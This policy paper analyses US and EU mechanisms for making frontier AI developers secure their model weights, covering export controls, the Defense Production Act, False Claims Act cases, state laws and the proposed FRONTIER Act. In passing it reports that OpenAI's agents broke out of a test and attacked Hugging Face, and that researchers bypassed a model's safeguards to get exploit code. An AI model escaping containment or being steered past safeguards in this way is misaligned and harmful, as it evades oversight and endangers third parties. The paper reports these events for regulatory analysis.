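| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Safeguards that rise with the hazard, checked by federal examiners | Standard | Policy paper |

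### Who should write the standard?

Most participants in this debate now accept some federal rules for frontier developers. They disagree mainly about whether the government, the companies or outside experts should decide what is good enough.

On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) signed a letter to Senate leaders with groups including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. The signatories ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They argue that technology companies have repeatedly shown they cannot set their own rules, and that transparency is not enough without binding standards. They cite the summer's incidents with groups of AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers.

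The letter does not mention model weights. A law could meet all the letter's demands by setting standards for how models behave and still leave the protection of weights to each company.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for licensing outside verifiers "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". The foundation argues that this uses the expertise, capacity and competitive incentives of the industry's specialists and leaves Commerce to set licensing criteria and step in when a catastrophe is imminent.

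The history of defense contracting gives this view some support. For example, DoD still holds contractors to Revision 2 of SP 800-171 instead of the current version. A verifier could change its requirements when attackers found a new method, without waiting for a regulation.

A verifier with about five possible clients has a reason to keep them happy. ARI's August blueprint would therefore start with government examiners and let accredited private verifiers assist them only once the market for verifiers is strong enough to resist capture by the industry. ARI (2026) also proposes that the government develop its standards in repeated cycles, using industry practice and independent expertise, to keep them current. The FRONTIER Act guards against capture with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing a license and an annual report to Congress on the market for verifiers.

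OpenAI has also called for mandatory federal rules and published a blueprint for them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a critique that cites the blueprint, warns that the main requirements of a June proposal depend on methods that do not exist yet. These requirements include evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably make compliance a condition of selling to the government. The institute also objects that the proposal covers several years of work in single sentences.

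The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act, which gives Commerce 180 days to write its rules. It is less serious for weight security than for most of the bill, because detailed measures already exist in the EU code and in publications by RAND and NIST. Commerce could adopt some of those while experts were still working out how to test for loss of control.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants the bill to include explicit rules on containment, meaning measures that keep a model inside the systems its developer has chosen. He sought these rules after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July. In August he told an audience that the bill assumes such measures without prescribing them, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). He also hoped for a committee vote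 in September. Containment rules could help protect model weights, because many of the controls that stop a model from copying itself to an outside server would also hinder a person trying to send the weights there.

Opponents of licensing worry about delay, since a company that waits for approval may fall behind foreign competitors that don't have to. This concern is reasonable for release approvals but weaker for protecting weights, because a competitor that steals a model gains the lead that moving faster was supposed to secure. Strong security also slows development, though, by limiting which researchers can see each other's work.

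President Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, and Congress was far from a consensus, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The administration has since become more demanding. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Like the defense proposals, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by January 3, 2027.

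## Can existing federal powers bind a developer without a contract or a new law?

The federal government can already give orders to an AI developer without a contract or a new law, and it did so in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and know-how abroad, to decide who could use two of Anthropic's models. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and took effect the same evening. But it set no standard for securing the models, and the department withdrew it after 18 days. The Defense Production Act could probably support a requirement that developers report on their security. The arrangements under President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI are voluntary.

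### The letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was for general release, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

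On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that until further notice the company would need a license to send either model to any other country or to give any foreign person access to it, wherever that person was. Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

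According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objects that a narrow bypass does not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

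The government and Anthropic still disagree about how dangerous the bypass was. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replies that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, and the government has published no contrary evidence.

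Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Mills puts the list at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The exemption also covered Anthropic's foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*). Fable 5 stayed under the controls until June 30, when Lutnick withdrew the June 12 letter. Anthropic restored access the next day.

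### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends to tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can send such a letter confidentially and without warning. As legal grounds for Lutnick's letter, BIS cited a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

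The part of the letter about employees rests on the idea of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Researchers on work visas count as foreign nationals under this rule, but citizens and permanent residents do not.

The weak point is the word "release", because a person who types a question into Fable gets an answer and never sees the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that the opinions are still on its website. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks it. The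 law firm also found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule, which concerns particular countries, to every foreign person.

Commerce's best answer is that access may give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to huge numbers of questions. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backward from a finished program to its source code, yet the rules still do not treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export.

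Members of Congress raised a separate problem on June 18, asking whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 act requires before it can control an emerging technology (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On June 23 one of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

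The government's case is much stronger for weights. Someone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture has the whole working model, so giving the weights to a foreign national probably is a release of technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay acknowledges. The June letter's control over customers was doubtful, but its control over employees who handle the weights matters most for lab security and is the part most likely to survive in court.

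### What control over transfer does for security

The letter bound Anthropic more than three months after the Pentagon had cut the company off, which no contract term could have done. It also governed which Anthropic staff could work with the company's best model, whether or not they did any government work. The industrial security rules, by contrast, require a cleared company to vet only the people who need classified information.

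But the letter restricted staff access by nationality, which is a poor measure of who might steal a model. It would have kept a trusted Canadian researcher away from Mythos while admitting an American engineer bribed by a foreign service. The engineer would break the law by passing on the weights, but the letter did not require Anthropic to vet staff, log copying or keep the weights on dedicated hardware.

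It also did not make careless storage an offense. In 2016 BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. A lab would not export its weights just by leaving them on a badly protected server that foreign hackers could reach. If a spy steals a company's technology, the company has not chosen to send it abroad either.

The letter named only two models, so it did not cover any successor Anthropic was training, or any model at OpenAI or Google. BIS could cover those models by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the technical features of concern and put models that have them in an existing holding category for newly controlled items. The Biden administration tried something similar in January 2025 with a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and tied some approvals for data centers abroad to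 security conditions. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025.

Export controls could impose a security standard only through licenses, because BIS can attach conditions to them. A lab with many foreign researchers would find it hard to work without a license, so it might accept demanding terms, including protections for a training cluster. There is a hint of this in the June case. Lutnick's June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), refers to Commerce's evaluation of "diversion risks" and to Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards".

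Anthropic's public promises were mostly about misuse. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It offered the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing resources for joint research. It also said it would work toward a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation, but did not say whether the standard would cover theft. The government used a very strong power to get better protection against hostile users, and nothing public suggests that it asked for better protection of the weights.

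### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry toward the needs of national defense. Its best-known power, in Title I, is to make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the act in February, when he wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions.

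Title I works better for ordering a product than for protecting one. The government could order a copy of a model on secure hardware, and the lab would have to fill that order ahead of others. An order to guard the lab's own training cluster would be harder to justify, because the lab would deliver nothing, and the regulations let a supplier reject an order for a service it doesn't perform.

Section 705 fits better. It allows the president to require reports from "any person", and to inspect records and premises, as necessary or appropriate to administer the act. Refusal is a crime punishable by up to $10,000 in fines, up to a year in prison, or both. Commerce has long used the section to make companies answer surveys about industries that the military depends on.

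Section 708 of the act also allows companies to make voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for defense purposes, and it gives anyone acting under one a defense against antitrust claims. Competing labs could use such an agreement to adopt the same costly protections at the same time. That would help with Anthropic's complaint that a developer falls behind if it stops to build defenses, but only if its rivals chose to join.

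President Biden used the reporting power in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 told Commerce to require regular reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The interim threshold was 10^26 training operations, which California, New York and Illinois later used. Companies had to report who held the weights, what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them, and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. In September 2024, BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never made the rule final. President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

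A new president could try again, and the argument is stronger now. In 2023 the military relied little on commercial frontier models, but it now has agreements to run them on classified networks, which gives the government a clear defense reason to ask how labs guard training against tampering. Because Section 705 applies to any person, the government could question a lab that has never sold to the Pentagon, and could ask about a model that nobody has bought.

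The objection is that Congress wrote the section to support defense production, not to supervise an industry. A survey every year or so looks much like what Commerce already does, but a permanent duty to report thefts within 72 hours looks more like regulation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Even a rule that survived a court challenge would produce only information, as Section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill would. Most of the act's powers, including this one, lapse unless Congress keeps renewing them.

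### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order directs agencies to create secret tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The National Security Agency's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

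Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. The export controls on Anthropic did not legally contradict that text, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them "a stark contradiction" of it. Section 3(c) grants no new power, but it does not forbid the use of old ones, and Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing authority. Commerce relied on the export laws, not on the order.

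The think tank's claim about how companies behaved afterward is better supported. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, June 25, 2026) reported that the administration had made the request without issuing an order. The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in early July. OpenAI had been working with officials since before the letter to Anthropic, so the letter was not the only cause. Still, OpenAI had a strong reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models overnight.

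The White House finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Officials discussed it with representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but the White House announced no agreements afterward, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House still had not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

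Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports some of the framework's terms, citing people briefed on it. The framework covers only closed models and does not clearly define which ones are advanced or risky enough to be covered. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) takes this to mean that the lab's own staff would lose some access to the model. If so, these terms would protect weights in ways the Pentagon's published terms do not.

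Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to release as possible, though, so the security terms would cover only about the last month of a model's development, not the training before it. The order also leaves unclear whom those terms are meant to restrain. It makes government access "subject to" cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements, which reads most naturally as protecting the lab from leaks by officials.

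The president's June 5, 2026 memorandum on national security uses of AI also depends on cooperation. It directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service suggests this could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. RAND thought SL5 would probably require this kind of help, which a lab can accept without a contract.

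At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to stop models hacking into systems, along with outside audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The reported terms cover risks from the models themselves but not espionage against the labs.

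### Speed, legal risk and durability

| Instrument | Speed | Main legal risk | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Hours | Whether using a model is an export | Commerce, at any time |
| Reports under the Defense Production Act | Months | Whether continuous AI reporting serves the act | A new president, or a lapse in the act |
| Voluntary framework | Two months from order to text | Little, since no company has to join | Either side |
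| Procurement contract | As long as negotiation takes | Little, if the company agrees | The contract's end |
| Statute | Often years | Constitutional challenges | Repeal, or federal override of a state law |

The June letter came quickly because one official could issue it without consulting the company, the public or, it seems, Congress. Procurement measures take much longer, as the Pentagon's slow progress on Section 1513 shows.

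The June directive's legal authority was doubtful and Anthropic thought the directive was wrong, but the company complied that evening and negotiated instead of suing. A court could have taken weeks to rule, and customers were without a service. The government can therefore get a company to comply quickly, at least once, by using a power that might fail in court. A company facing a permanent burden would have more reason to sue.

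The greater weakness of these powers is that the requirements they impose can end quickly. Biden's reporting program ended with a signature after less than 15 months. The export controls ended after 18 days, leaving only promises from Anthropic that the company could revise. SB 53, by contrast, has stayed in force despite a federal campaign against state AI laws.

Protecting weights against state hackers can mean rebuilding data centers and reorganizing research, which takes years. A lab is unlikely to pay for that work to satisfy an order that the commerce secretary might withdraw two weeks later or a successor might reverse. These powers are better suited to an emergency. If officials learned that a foreign service had recruited someone inside a lab, an export-control letter could cut off foreign nationals' access to the weights that night. The contracts and statutes now in force offer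 nothing as quick.

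## How is compliance checked, and what follows a breach?

Under both routes, an AI developer mostly checks its own security. The routes differ more in what can happen afterward. The Department of Defense can send assessors to examine a contractor's covered systems, and a contractor that knowingly misstates its security can owe three times the government's loss. Under the state laws on frontier AI, no outsider has a routine right to inspect a developer's security until Illinois requires audits in 2028. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, about what each of the two largest labs earns in ten minutes.

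### Who checks a defense contractor?

A contractor that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) first scores itself against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171. It starts from a perfect score of 110 and subtracts one, three or five points for each unmet requirement, depending on how serious the gap is, so the score can fall as low as -203. The contractor enters the result in a DoD database that contracting officers consult.

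Under CMMC, approved private assessors would have checked many of these scores, but the July pause suspended that plan. The main remaining outside check is the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center, a DoD unit that sends government staff to assess contractors. The government supervises classified work more closely. It reviews cleared companies itself and can invalidate a clearance.

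### What the Pentagon's auditors found

For years, companies bidding for DoD contracts simply attested that they met SP 800-171 or would do so. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) brings together five audits of 29 contractors, published between 2018 and 2023. The auditors consistently found that DoD contracting officials had not set up a process to verify that contractors complied.

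The audits found basic weaknesses. Four of the five found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and four found contractors that did not protect CUI on removable media such as USB drives. One of the five, from June 2020, covered the protection of DoD's own AI data and technology. It assessed only two contractors but led to 14 cybersecurity recommendations.

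These findings don't show what share of all contractors fell short. The DoD Office of Inspector General did not choose its sample at random for the largest audit, which the defense secretary requested. Still, the same faults recurred among missile defense suppliers, university researchers and ordinary companies, so they were probably common.

DoD was slow to respond. In October 2023, 24 of the recommendations on officials' oversight were still open, some after four years. A rule from late 2020 required contractors to record a score but did not apply to existing contracts. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned in 2022 that weaknesses under those contracts could remain undetected.

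CMMC was meant to solve this by replacing contractors' self-assessments with outside assessments. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* describes a 2025 audit which found that DoD had not effectively applied its own procedures for checking that assessment firms were eligible before authorizing them. With the pause, DoD again relies on self-assessment, though it now has a recorded score that investigators can compare with the contractor's actual security.

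### What a false score costs

The False Claims Act is the government's strongest enforcement tool. Anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim (up to $27,018 in 2023). "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard of the truth. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery.

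The clearest case is MORSECORP, a Massachusetts software company that paid $4.6 million in March 2025. It reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was -142, but the company left the old figure in DoD's database until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. MORSECORP admitted these facts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, and also admitted that an outside firm had hosted its email without meeting the required standards. The whistleblower who sued was the company's head of security (Foley, 2025), and he received $851,000.

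LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself a perfect score of 110, but government assessors later scored it at -170 (National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026)). In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144, with no finding of liability. Its score was wrong by 280 points and the other company's by 246, on a scale that spans only 313.

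Raytheon's case is the closest to an AI lab's situation, because it concerned an internal development system. The government alleged that Raytheon had no security plan for the system and had used it on 29 defense contracts and subcontracts. Raytheon and Nightwing, which had since bought the business, agreed in May 2025 to pay $8.4 million (U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*). The security rules would not have covered the system if it had held no defense information, and the same is true of a lab's training cluster.

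In September 2026, Honeywell Aerospace settled for about $2 million over one of its networks (Wulf, Belk and Tarosky, 2026, *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*).

Three of the four cases began with a current or former employee, and LOGZONE's began with a government assessment. The penalties also came late: Raytheon settled in 2025 over alleged failures from 2015 to 2021. On that timeline, a spy would have years to steal a lab's model weights before the lab was penalized for misdescribing how it guarded them.

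The government did not have to prove a theft, because a false statement about security was enough. In its announcements about MORSECORP, LOGZONE and Raytheon, the Justice Department did not allege that hackers took anything. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a theft of model weights generally becomes reportable only if someone is hurt.

The False Claims Act punishes lies about security rather than weak security itself, so a company that honestly reports a security score of -142 may lose business but has not made a false claim. A false statement must also be material to the government's decision to pay. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that if the government regularly pays a contractor despite knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. A department in a hurry to get frontier models might keep paying a lab despite security gaps it knew about, which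 would weaken any later case against the lab.

### Remedies inside the agreement, and the gap for OTAs

DoD can also act without going to court. A company that lacks the CMMC status a contract requires cannot win that contract. In June 2022 DoD reminded its contracting officers that they may withhold progress payments, decline to extend a contract or terminate it if the contractor fails to implement SP 800-171.

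Each of these also hurts DoD, which may lose a product it wants. A small supplier of logistics services is easier to replace than one of the few companies able to build a frontier model. DoD did cut off Anthropic in February, but over limits on the use of its models, not over its security.

Most of these remedies do not apply automatically to other transaction agreements (OTAs), which are exempt from the procurement rules. DoD can still withhold payment or end an OTA, but under the terms it negotiated. If an OTA pays a lab for reaching technical milestones and none of them concerns security, officials have little basis for refusing payment over an unsecured server.

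The False Claims Act does apply to other transaction agreements (OTAs), because it covers any request for federal money "under a contract or otherwise". If a lab won an OTA partly by telling officials that it kept its weights on dedicated hardware, knowing this was untrue, the government could sue even if the agreement never mentioned hardware. But if officials never asked about the weights, the lab would have made no false statement for the government to sue over.

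The money at stake under the False Claims Act would also be small, because the Act bases damages on what the government paid, which is unrelated to the value of a lab's model weights. DoD committed about $2 million to each of three labs when it signed their 2025 awards, so triple damages would be about $6 million per lab. For a government-wide license priced at $1, triple damages would be $3, plus penalties for each false claim.

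### Who enforces the state laws?

Only the state attorney general can sue for a fine under California's law. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the fine at $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and expressly covers a company's failure to follow its own framework. The section applies only to large frontier developers, so it sets no fine for smaller ones that fail to report critical safety incidents, although they are also required to do so.

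Illinois and New York also leave enforcement to their attorneys general. Both allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to DLA Piper (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither state lets private citizens sue over a violation, according to Wilson Sonsini, so an employee could not bring a suit like the one MORSECORP's head of security brought over the company's Pentagon contracts.

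None of the three states inspects a lab's security. California's officials read what companies publish and report, and the law keeps incident reports out of public records. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of those incidents without naming the companies. The summaries would not include a lab that had quietly dropped its own rule on copying weights.

An attorney general can demand documents once an investigation begins. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16. The company replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major lab has identified (Boone,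 *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI relies on state laws older than SB 53. It asks a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from conduct he alleges was risky. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines, which may be one reason he used other laws. California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 by early December 2026, including over the watchdog group's February complaint.

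Other states have also used general powers. Pennsylvania, which has no law like SB 53, joined a 15-state coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026)). States can therefore use existing law against a lab after a public disaster. Such law is less suited to an unpublicized theft of weights, because the state may never learn of it and the lab would be the victim.

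### Enforcement in the European Union

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers under Article 101 up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and request access to source code. It can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

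These powers concern documents and models more than buildings. Signatories of the EU code agree to keep an internal registry of devices that hold model parameters, and an official could ask for it to check that it exists. Finding out whether a data center's guards do their job would be harder.

### What verifiers would add

The verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act would see much more than any of these officials. The U.S. House of Representatives' July text would require the largest developers to give their verifier timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. Refusing would cost up to $1 million a day. Because the verifier's work would not be limited to government data, it could examine the training cluster, which CMMC assessors would have no reason to visit.

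The new under secretary of commerce could also order the verifier to do an extra assessment at any time, including after a theft of weights. If the verifier concluded that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have seven days to report this to both the department and the lab.

A verifier would have mixed incentives to be careful. Commerce would have to revoke its license if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the verifier had already flagged the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill would shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Commerce would therefore be the main check on verifiers, and DoD's trouble vetting a similar group of private assessors shows that effective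 supervision isn't guaranteed.

### How large are the sanctions?

The table shows how long a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue would take to earn the amount of each maximum penalty. That revenue is about half of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined total in July 2026.

| Regime | Who can look inside, and when | Largest fine or damages | Time to earn it | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
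| Defense contracts | DoD's assessors, on systems that hold CUI; investigators after a tip | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty per claim | 1 hour if the loss is $2 million; 4 days if it is $200 million | Reinstatement, double back pay and, for those who sue for the government, a share of the recovery |
| California | Attorney general, in an investigation | $1 million per violation | 10 minutes | Court orders and legal fees, for certain employees |
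| New York, from 2027 | Attorney general, in an investigation | $1 million, then $3 million | 10 minutes, then half an hour | None in the act itself |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Attorney general, in an investigation; an outside auditor every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 10 minutes, then half an hour | Similar to California's |
| EU AI Act | European Commission, on request | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days | The EU's whistleblower directive |
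| FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) | An auditor every year; for the largest developers, a licensed verifier | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | 10 minutes for each day; nearly 2 hours for each day | None listed |

Fines per violation are hard to compare because the total depends largely on how a court counts violations. If a lab ignored its two-person rule for copying weights throughout a year, California could treat that as one violation or as hundreds. The FRONTIER Act counts each day as a separate violation, so the same year could bring $365 million in fines, which is still under 1% of the lab's revenue.

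A company that cared only about the fine would find it cheaper to break the state laws than to rebuild a data center. In practice, a lab would also lose customers and face awkward questions from investors, and a court order to change its practices could cost much more than any fine. Of the laws already in force, only the EU's carries a fine comparable to the cost of serious security.

Under the contract route, the larger threat for a contractor that breaches is losing future business. This is a strong threat to LOGZONE, which depends on government work, but a weak one to a lab that gets a fraction of a percent of its revenue from DoD.

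### Who will tell?

Employees exposed most of the known defense cases, so the treatment of whistleblowers may matter more than the maximum fine. Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblowers in the MORSECORP, Raytheon and Honeywell cases each received about 18% of the settlement. Under the same Act, a company that fires an employee for reporting a false claim can owe double back pay, and this protection also covers contractors and agents.

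California's law offers much less. Staff can sue over retaliation, but the law's whistleblower provisions provide only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The provisions cover certain employees but not contractors' staff. Illinois copied these protections, but New York's act has none, so staff there must rely on the state's general labor law.

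Federal proposals have become weaker on whistleblower protection. The June draft that became the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers in its table of contents. The July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no such section. The bill would let anyone report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but confidentiality doesn't protect an engineer whose employer guesses who made the report.

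The strongest protection generally doesn't cover the secrets that matter most to AI labs, such as unreleased models. An engineer who knows that a lab falsified the security score for its servers holding military records can sue and may receive a large payout. But if the engineer knows that anyone on the research team can copy an unreleased model, there is no false claim to sue over unless the lab told the government that access was restricted.

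### What this suggests for plans that companies write themselves

The Pentagon's contractors were easier to check than AI developers will be under the state laws. They all had to meet the same 110 requirements, used the same scoring method and could face triple damages for lying. Auditors still found contractors that did not enforce multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and two companies reported perfect or near-perfect scores when their actual scores were far below zero.

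A developer subject to SB 53 writes its own requirements, and there is no common score that could turn out to be wrong. If its plan promises "appropriate access controls" for weights, an investigator would struggle to show a violation even with full access to the servers. Its lawyers can also remove specific promises from the plan, which a defense contractor could not do with the requirements in SP 800-171.

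AI labs may comply better than defense contractors because they are guarding their own most valuable asset. A contractor guards the government's information and bears only part of the loss if someone steals it. Audits should also be easier to staff because there are few frontier developers. DoD had more than 180,000 active contracts in October 2023 and could not find enough assessors, but a dozen labs would need only a dozen audits a year.

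Self-interest gives a lab reason to prevent only its own losses, which are smaller than the harm a stolen model could do to everyone else. MORSECORP's business depended on the Pentagon's trust, yet it left a false security score in place for 11 months after its consultant had given it the correct one.

The small number of labs is the better reason for optimism, because it makes outside checks affordable. The Illinois audits will be the first test of such checks, but an auditor will have little to check if the lab's plan is vague. Government assessors could mark LOGZONE down by 280 points because someone other than LOGZONE had written the list of requirements.

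## Which companies and systems does each route reach?

California's law probably requires OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) to have a plan for protecting their model weights. It may also apply to Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, but the public does not know whether any of them has trained a large enough model. The Department of Defense (DoD) has agreements with more companies, but its security rules mostly protect government data. At best, they also protect the copies of a model that the military uses. A well-funded start-up with no products on sale could train one of the world's strongest models and have almost no security duties under either route.

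### The companies

The table shows where each company stood in early December 2026. The $100 million test comes from the Banks–Gillibrand bill on DoD's largest AI suppliers, and the $500 million revenue test comes from the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the EU's strictest rules start at 10^25.

| Company | DoD agreement for AI | Worth $100 million? | Training compute of its largest model | Revenue over $500 million a year? |
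|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 award and 2026 classified agreement | Yes, counting the ceiling | Above 10^26 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 2025 award, status unclear; DoD has excluded the company since February 2026 | Only if the 2025 award still stands | Very probably above 10^26 | Yes |
| Google | 2025 award and 2026 classified agreement | Yes, counting the ceiling | Very probably above 10^26 | Yes |
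| SpaceX (xAI) | 2025 award and 2026 classified agreement | Yes, counting the ceiling | Above 10^26 | Yes |
| Meta | None announced | No | Above 10^25, probably above 10^26 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2026 classified agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| Amazon | 2026 classified agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
| NVIDIA | 2026 classified agreement | Unknown | Above 10^25; unknown for 10^26 | Yes |
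| Reflection | 2026 classified agreement | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| A US start-up with nothing on sale | None | No | Could be above 10^26 | No |
| Mistral (France) | None announced | No | Probably above 10^25; unknown for 10^26 | Unknown |
| DeepSeek and Moonshot (China) | None | No | Unknown | Unknown |

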